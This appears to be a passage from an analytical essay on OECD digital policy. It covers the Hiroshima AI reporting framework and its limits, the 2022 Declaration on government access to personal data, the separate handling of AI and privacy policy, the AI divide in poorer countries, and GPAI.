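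Some of the leading developers gave little detail, even though they had the most staff and expertise. Bogen and colleagues found that these companies relied heavily on documents they had already published, sometimes giving links instead of answers. Companies can later change or delete the linked pages, which makes it harder to compare reports from year to year.

These are serious problems for Plonk's "apples-to-apples" comparison. A reader can't tell which of two companies is safer if one describes a model and the other describes a committee.

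### Version 2.0 and the EU AI Act

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The form is simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms. According to the OECD (2026), it also takes account of AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in the Observatory's catalogue.

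The separate roles directly address one of Bogen and colleagues' criticisms. They also recommended that reports state which parts outside auditors had checked, what the auditors found and when. The OECD announced no such change, and it still does not verify the answers.

More than 50 organisations pledged at a G7 event in May to use the new version. By 19 November, more than half of them, including Amazon, Capgemini and Mistral AI, had not published a 2026 report. Some may still do so, since reporting is open all year.

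Version 2.0 of the reporting framework is only loosely aligned with the EU AI Act. It follows the Hiroshima code and other widely used approaches to risk management, and the launch announcement does not mention the Act. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a Hiroshima report does not fulfil any of a company's legal duties in Europe, though the company may be able to reuse some of its documents.

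Binding EU law may shape the voluntary reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good practice in the reports may therefore result more from regulation than from the code.

In its press pack for the G7 meeting, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the French government both praised the EU for passing the world's first binding AI law and called the voluntary Hiroshima process the main multilateral mechanism for governing AI. It also wanted to ensure that no company gained an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. Voluntary reporting can't ensure this, because a company that prefers laxer rules can decline to report.

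### Are unverified reports useful to regulators?

Critics can fairly object that companies choose whether to report and what to include, and face little consequence if they leave out unflattering information. At the session in Riyadh, a speaker from Meta described the company as an early adopter of the G7 code, but Meta does not appear on the OECD's list of reports. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report.

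Plonk made her remarks before there were any reports to criticise, but they include a reply to such criticism. Regulators start with very little information, so even incomplete reports in a common format give them more than they had. This argument is sound but limited. An official drafting a rule on capability thresholds can now see which companies say they use them and what they call them. Customers and journalists can also hold a company to what it has said publicly.

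The reply works less well for the information regulators need most, which is about failures and companies that would rather not report. The economics behind Plonk's own malware report suggests that the problem is weak incentives. Internet providers did more about infected computers when other networks made inaction expensive, but a questionnaire carries no comparable penalty for a bad answer or for not responding. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could supply some of that pressure by considering reports when they award contracts or funding. For firms that still refuse, a regulator needs legal powers like those behind the EU AI Act, which makes technical documentation compulsory.

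## Data governance and cooperation between countries

A company can decline to answer the OECD's questionnaire on AI, but it usually can't refuse police or intelligence agencies that have a legal right to its customers' data. This causes disputes between countries when the data is stored abroad. A European who uses an American email service may have messages stored in the United States, where American agencies can demand them. If European authorities think American law protects those messages too weakly, they can stop companies from sending them to the United States.

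In its July 2020 Schrems II ruling, the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because it found US surveillance disproportionate and saw no effective way for Europeans to challenge it. Companies could still use standard contracts, but they had to assess the destination country's laws themselves, as Léonard and Dumont explain in *Navigating cross-border data transfers*. Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, writes in *Gentlemen's Rules for Reading Each Other's Mail* (2023) that some European regulators then treated even a theoretical risk of US government access as unacceptable.

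The OECD's privacy guidelines, which date from 1980, did not help with this because they make exceptions for national security and law enforcement. A review completed in 2021 identified a critical gap, the lack of any shared account of how governments limit their own access to data. The OECD treats the problem as part of "data free flow with trust", a phrase from 2019 for letting data cross borders while managing the risks.

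### The 2022 Declaration on government access

The OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022) was an attempt to fill that gap. Ministers and other representatives of the 38 OECD members and the EU adopted it in Gran Canaria on 14 December 2022. It has seven principles:

- Legal basis: binding law, made by democratic institutions, sets out when and how agencies may obtain data.
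- Legitimate aims: agencies seek data only for specified purposes, take no more than those purposes justify, and never use access to suppress dissent.
- Approvals: the law says who must approve a request in advance, and is stricter when the intrusion is more serious.
- Data handling: only authorised staff handle the data, and they keep it secure and only for as long as the law allows.
- Transparency: the public can read the law, and oversight bodies report on whether agencies obey it.
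- Oversight: impartial bodies, such as courts or parliamentary committees, can investigate agencies and act on breaches.
- Redress: people can obtain a remedy for unlawful access, such as deletion of the data.

Suppose police in one member country are investigating an online fraud and want a suspect's messages from an email company in another. The Declaration applies if the law of the police's own country lets them order a company abroad to hand over the messages. That law must allow the order for this kind of crime, and the police should request only messages from the months of the fraud. Because reading messages is a serious intrusion, the law may require a judge's approval, while a request for the name on the account might need a lower level of approval. Only authorised staff may then handle the messages.

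The police do not have to warn the suspect, but the company may publish the total number of orders it receives. An oversight body can later examine the file. If the order turns out to be unlawful, the suspect can seek to have the messages deleted, though secrecy rules may prevent some people from ever learning that an agency had their data.

As Propp reads the Declaration, its seven principles do not cover "direct access", such as when an intelligence agency taps a cable abroad without telling the company that owns it. Direct access was among the practices that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 when he leaked documents on US surveillance, and it was the one that made other countries most suspicious of American agencies.

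### Who negotiated it and what they left out

The OECD's digital policy committee began work on the text in February 2021. A drafting group of experts from 33 member countries and the EU met 18 times. National security and law enforcement officials did much of the negotiating, and they seldom discuss their methods with other countries in this way.

Plonk headed the division that served the committee. According to the background note to the text, "the OECD" identified the seven principles from the group's meetings, outside advice and two surveys. Staff normally do such work, so her division probably did much of it. Plonk also promoted the project. The International Association of Privacy Professionals lists a talk by her on the aftermath of Schrems II in 2021 and two on government access in 2023. But the hardest choices were up to governments, whose ministers made the commitments.

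Talks broke down for a time in mid-2021, mainly because the United States and the EU disagreed over whether to cover direct access. The United States also wanted the text to stop members from restricting data flows to any country that complied with the principles. That would in effect have forced the EU to approve transfers to the United States, and the EU resisted. Under the final wording, governments treat compliance as "a positive contribution" when they apply their own transfer rules. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, said countries would still need bilateral arrangements, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

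Propp shows how carefully the negotiators chose their words elsewhere in the Declaration. European courts ask whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and the Declaration adds "reasonableness", the test American lawyers prefer. It requires "impartial" oversight, although an assembly of the world's data protection authorities had wanted "independent" oversight. The principles describe what members say they already do, and each country interprets them under its own law. A government could therefore sign without changing anything, which helps explain why security agencies accepted the text.

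The Declaration still has some value because it gives outsiders a public standard for criticising a member that falls short, and there was no intergovernmental text on the subject before 2022.

### Business support and the gap over purchased data

In *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* (2022), the International Chamber of Commerce called the Declaration "ground-breaking" and hoped it would become a foundation for legally secure data transfers. Companies had an interest in the Declaration because they receive the demands for data and bear the cost when regulators block transfers.

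Civil society groups had been mostly shut out of the process. CSISAC (2022), the council that represents them at the OECD, said it was excluded after one meeting in 2021, apart from a briefing in summer 2022. It saw an unfinished draft, had "meaningful concerns" about it, and first read the final text when everyone else did. The council accepted that talks with intelligence officials were sensitive but objected, fairly, to secrecy after governments had agreed the text. Propp attributes the restrictions to the OECD Secretariat and thinks it probably feared leaks. If so, Plonk's staff had a direct part in that choice, though governments may have insisted on it.

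The largest gap besides direct access concerns data that governments buy. Phone apps collect people's locations, and brokers sell the records. CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank, reported that US agencies have increasingly bought these records without a warrant, subpoena or court order. In the fraud case, the police might need a judge's approval to demand a suspect's location history from a phone company, but could buy much the same information from a broker without any approval.

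Ministers knew about this. The Declaration notes calls from "stakeholders" for more work on purchased data, publicly available data and voluntary disclosures. The US privacy group EPIC highlighted this passage in *OECD Countries Adopt Agreement on Government Access to Personal Data* (2022). But the ministers promised nothing in response, so a government that buys data in bulk can truthfully say it supports all seven principles.

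### Use of the Declaration since 2022

The EU approved a replacement for Privacy Shield in July 2023, seven months after the Declaration. A US executive order of October 2022 is a more likely cause than the Declaration, because only the order changed the safeguards on American intelligence agencies. The Declaration may have helped politically, since the European Commission published its draft approval in the same week that ministers met in Gran Canaria.

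There is no clear public example from 2025 or 2026 of a government relying on the Declaration to allow a data transfer. In December 2024 Clarisse Girot, an OECD official, spoke of continuing efforts to promote it, according to Digital Watch's *WS #102 Harmonising approaches for data free flow with trust*. The EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection as equivalent on 27 January 2026, according to *Data transfers in 2025*, a review by the law firm Arthur Cox. Brazil was not among the countries that adopted the Declaration in 2022, so the EU evidently doesn't require a country to have adopted it before recognising its data protection as equivalent.

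Companies may get more use out of the Declaration. Léonard and Dumont suggest that firms use its principles as a checklist when an agency asks for data and when they assess the risks of sending data to another country. But they summarize the principles as requiring an independent authority to approve requests in advance. The Declaration says only that stricter requirements "may include" approval by a judge or another impartial body, and it allows some access without prior approval. A company that relied on their summary would sometimes expect governments to do more than they had promised.

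### Privacy and AI

AI raises a related problem within governments, where officials who work on AI and those who work on privacy often deal with the same systems separately. For example, AI specialists may tell a developer of medical software that it needs more records from minority patients so that the software works equally well for them. A privacy regulator may ask what right the developer has to collect those records. Both concerns are reasonable, and the developer has to satisfy both.

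In her opening remarks at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Riyadh in December 2024, Plonk said the OECD had recently set up an expert group on AI, data and privacy. The group belongs to a larger network, which she put at more than 400 people, according to the IGF captions. It had contributed to an OECD report in June 2024. According to the OECD's *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, the group's members came from industry, regulators, civil society and universities, and two groups of government representatives also contributed to the report.

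The main finding of the OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) is that the AI and privacy policy communities work in "silos". This leads to misunderstandings, makes it harder to comply with rules and enforce them, and hides what national laws have in common. The report compares the OECD's privacy guidelines with its AI Principles, reviews national initiatives and suggests areas for cooperation. The World Law Group's *Key Aspects of the New OECD Report on Artificial Intelligence* describes practical guidance for AI developers and privacy regulators as a possible next step. Common guidance might reduce the contradictory advice given to the medical developer, but someone would still have to decide how many records it may collect.

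The OECD's later activity on sharing data for AI has focused more on particular sectors and techniques. In 2024 Girot highlighted its work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without seeing all of it. In February 2026 the OECD and the Dutch government held a session in New Delhi on AI in food systems, whose topics included access to good agricultural data. The following month the OECD published a guest post by Marie Langé and four co-authors on VIADUCT, a project that looks at ethical data sharing and the limits of scraping (automatically copying material from websites). Its starting point is that data for training AI is scarce, though it appears abundant.

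### Plonk on the AI divide

Poorer countries' more basic problem is that they lack much of what they would need to use AI at all. Plonk discussed this by video link in June 2025, at a session India organised at the next Internet Governance Forum, in Norway. The record, the IGF's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025), again consists of uncorrected captions.

She began with policy, noting that many governments lack the staff and institutions to write an AI strategy or take part in international talks. The OECD's database of AI policies covered more than 72 jurisdictions, and she wanted countries to learn from each other's entries as well as submit their own. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union said in the same session that about 55% of countries reported having no AI policy or strategy, or not the right one.

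Computing power was another gap. AI models run on specialised chips, and a country without them has to rent capacity elsewhere. Plonk said that the OECD was developing a way to measure the computing power available in each country, to give investors and governments better evidence. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the session that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 of these chips, and Lamanauskas said that the continent had 1.8% of the world's data centres and 17% of its people. Those figures measure different things, and neither shows how much capacity an African researcher can get, so the OECD's measure might help. By February 2026, ministers in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had listed "new live data on AI compute capacity" among its key projects.

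Plonk mentioned finance more briefly, as a difficulty for small firms in particular. AI companies now attract 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), though this global total doesn't show how much reaches poorer countries.

Plonk argued that governments should separate education from training, because schoolchildren, workers and older people need different programmes. On language, she pointed to the OECD's website, where users can read news about AI and reports of AI incidents in many languages. The site is useful to officials but addresses only a small part of the problem. Cina Lawson, Togo's digital minister, was more worried that AI systems are built in foreign languages and on foreign data, and that cultures missing from these systems might in effect cease to exist.

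Plonk ended by saying that adoption, meaning how widely industries and public services use AI, would be the "game changer", especially in developing countries. One reason to agree is the estimate in Cormann's keynote that adoption could raise annual labour productivity growth in OECD and G20 countries by up to one percentage point over the next decade. Plonk's 2024 figure of about 8% of firms using AI, most of them large, is a poor guide to current use because AI has spread quickly since then.

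### Sharma's objection

Sharad Sharma, founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, spoke soon afterwards and was much less patient with international cooperation. He treated social media as the first widespread use of AI and thought it had shifted power from citizens to states and from consumers to companies. He concluded that the past 10 to 15 years of internet governance had failed and that "more of the same" would be a disaster.

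He proposed building legal rules into the technology, combining private innovation with public digital systems, and creating public infrastructure that would let countries and companies share data while keeping control of it. His model was India's state-backed systems for identity and payments. He said India now handles more than 60% of the world's digital transactions.

Sharma's history is too simple, since social media might have done more harm with no cooperation at all. India is also an unusual model. An Indian official in the session said that the country already had plenty of skilled engineers, which Togo and Antigua and Barbuda do not have. But Sharma had a point about results. Plonk wanted cooperation to show "what's working and what's not working", which the OECD's database of announced policies can't do on its own.

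The two positions are partly compatible. A government that wanted to copy India's approach would benefit from knowing how much computing power it had and what had failed elsewhere, but it would also need money and engineers, which shared evidence can't provide.

In a second round, the moderator, the French ambassador Henri Verdier, asked each speaker for one concrete idea. Plonk spoke for well under a minute, inviting countries to join GPAI and mentioning its work on AI in agriculture and transport. She did not use the chance to address Sharma's criticism, perhaps because the session was running late.

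### GPAI and the case for a universal forum

GPAI began in 2020 as a separate group of governments and experts, with its secretariat hosted by the OECD. In July 2024, GPAI and OECD members agreed in New Delhi to combine their AI work under GPAI's name. The partnership is founded on the OECD AI Principles, but countries outside the OECD can join, and it seeks new members "on the basis of shared values". In a statement, the chairs of its ministerial council say that countries meet in GPAI "on equal footing" and welcome Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members (GPAI, 2026). Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and the Principles include democratic values, so members seem to interpret "shared values" broadly.

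GPAI members outside the OECD do have equal footing within the partnership. Singapore, for example, chaired its February 2026 council with Korea. The OECD Secretariat supports GPAI and reports to it on the work, but only the OECD Council can amend the AI Principles. A country such as Singapore can therefore help choose GPAI's projects without having a vote on the principles behind them. This may not matter much to a small government that mainly wants data and advice.

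Some diplomats think this is still too narrow. At the Riyadh session, a French ambassador, unnamed in the IGF captions, praised the OECD's work but said "we also need a universal conversation". He feared that separate groups of countries would compete by weakening their rules. In 2025, Gill similarly argued for a regular UN dialogue on AI governance, alongside an independent scientific panel, and said others could learn from the experience of China, which is not in GPAI.

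The members of GPAI, Plonk's preferred forum, already agree on principles and can get on with projects. A universal forum would be slower and would probably agree on less. But if the worry is that countries will compete to weaken their rules, the countries outside GPAI matter most, and GPAI can't bind even its own members. Governments can support both kinds of forum, as France does.

### The India summit and the AI Policy Toolkit

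Plonk, Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Karine Perset wrote a post for the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. There are two versions of the OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action*, one of which was online by 10 February. The other is probably their post, because the OECD dates that post 18 February.

The later version mostly lists events, including a session on the Hiroshima reporting framework and a call for open-source tools that test whether AI is safe. It argues that governments are moving from writing strategies to using AI, and that the summit should "rebalance the global AI conversation" towards classrooms, clinics and farms. The OECD's earlier version makes the contrast sharper, calling frontier models and long-term risks "critical" but raising questions about jobs and access to healthcare alongside them. It also discusses AI's growing energy demand at more length.

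Only the earlier version mentions a new toolkit to help policymakers align their work with the AI Principles. This appears to be the AI Policy Toolkit, which GPAI was then developing with countries and organisations outside its membership. By mid-2026 the OECD website described it as a way for governments to map their existing AI policies, identify priorities and look up examples from elsewhere.

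The toolkit addresses the first gap Plonk described in Norway, the lack of policy capacity. A ministry with two people working on AI could use it to prepare a strategy without hiring consultants, but it would not help the country obtain chips.
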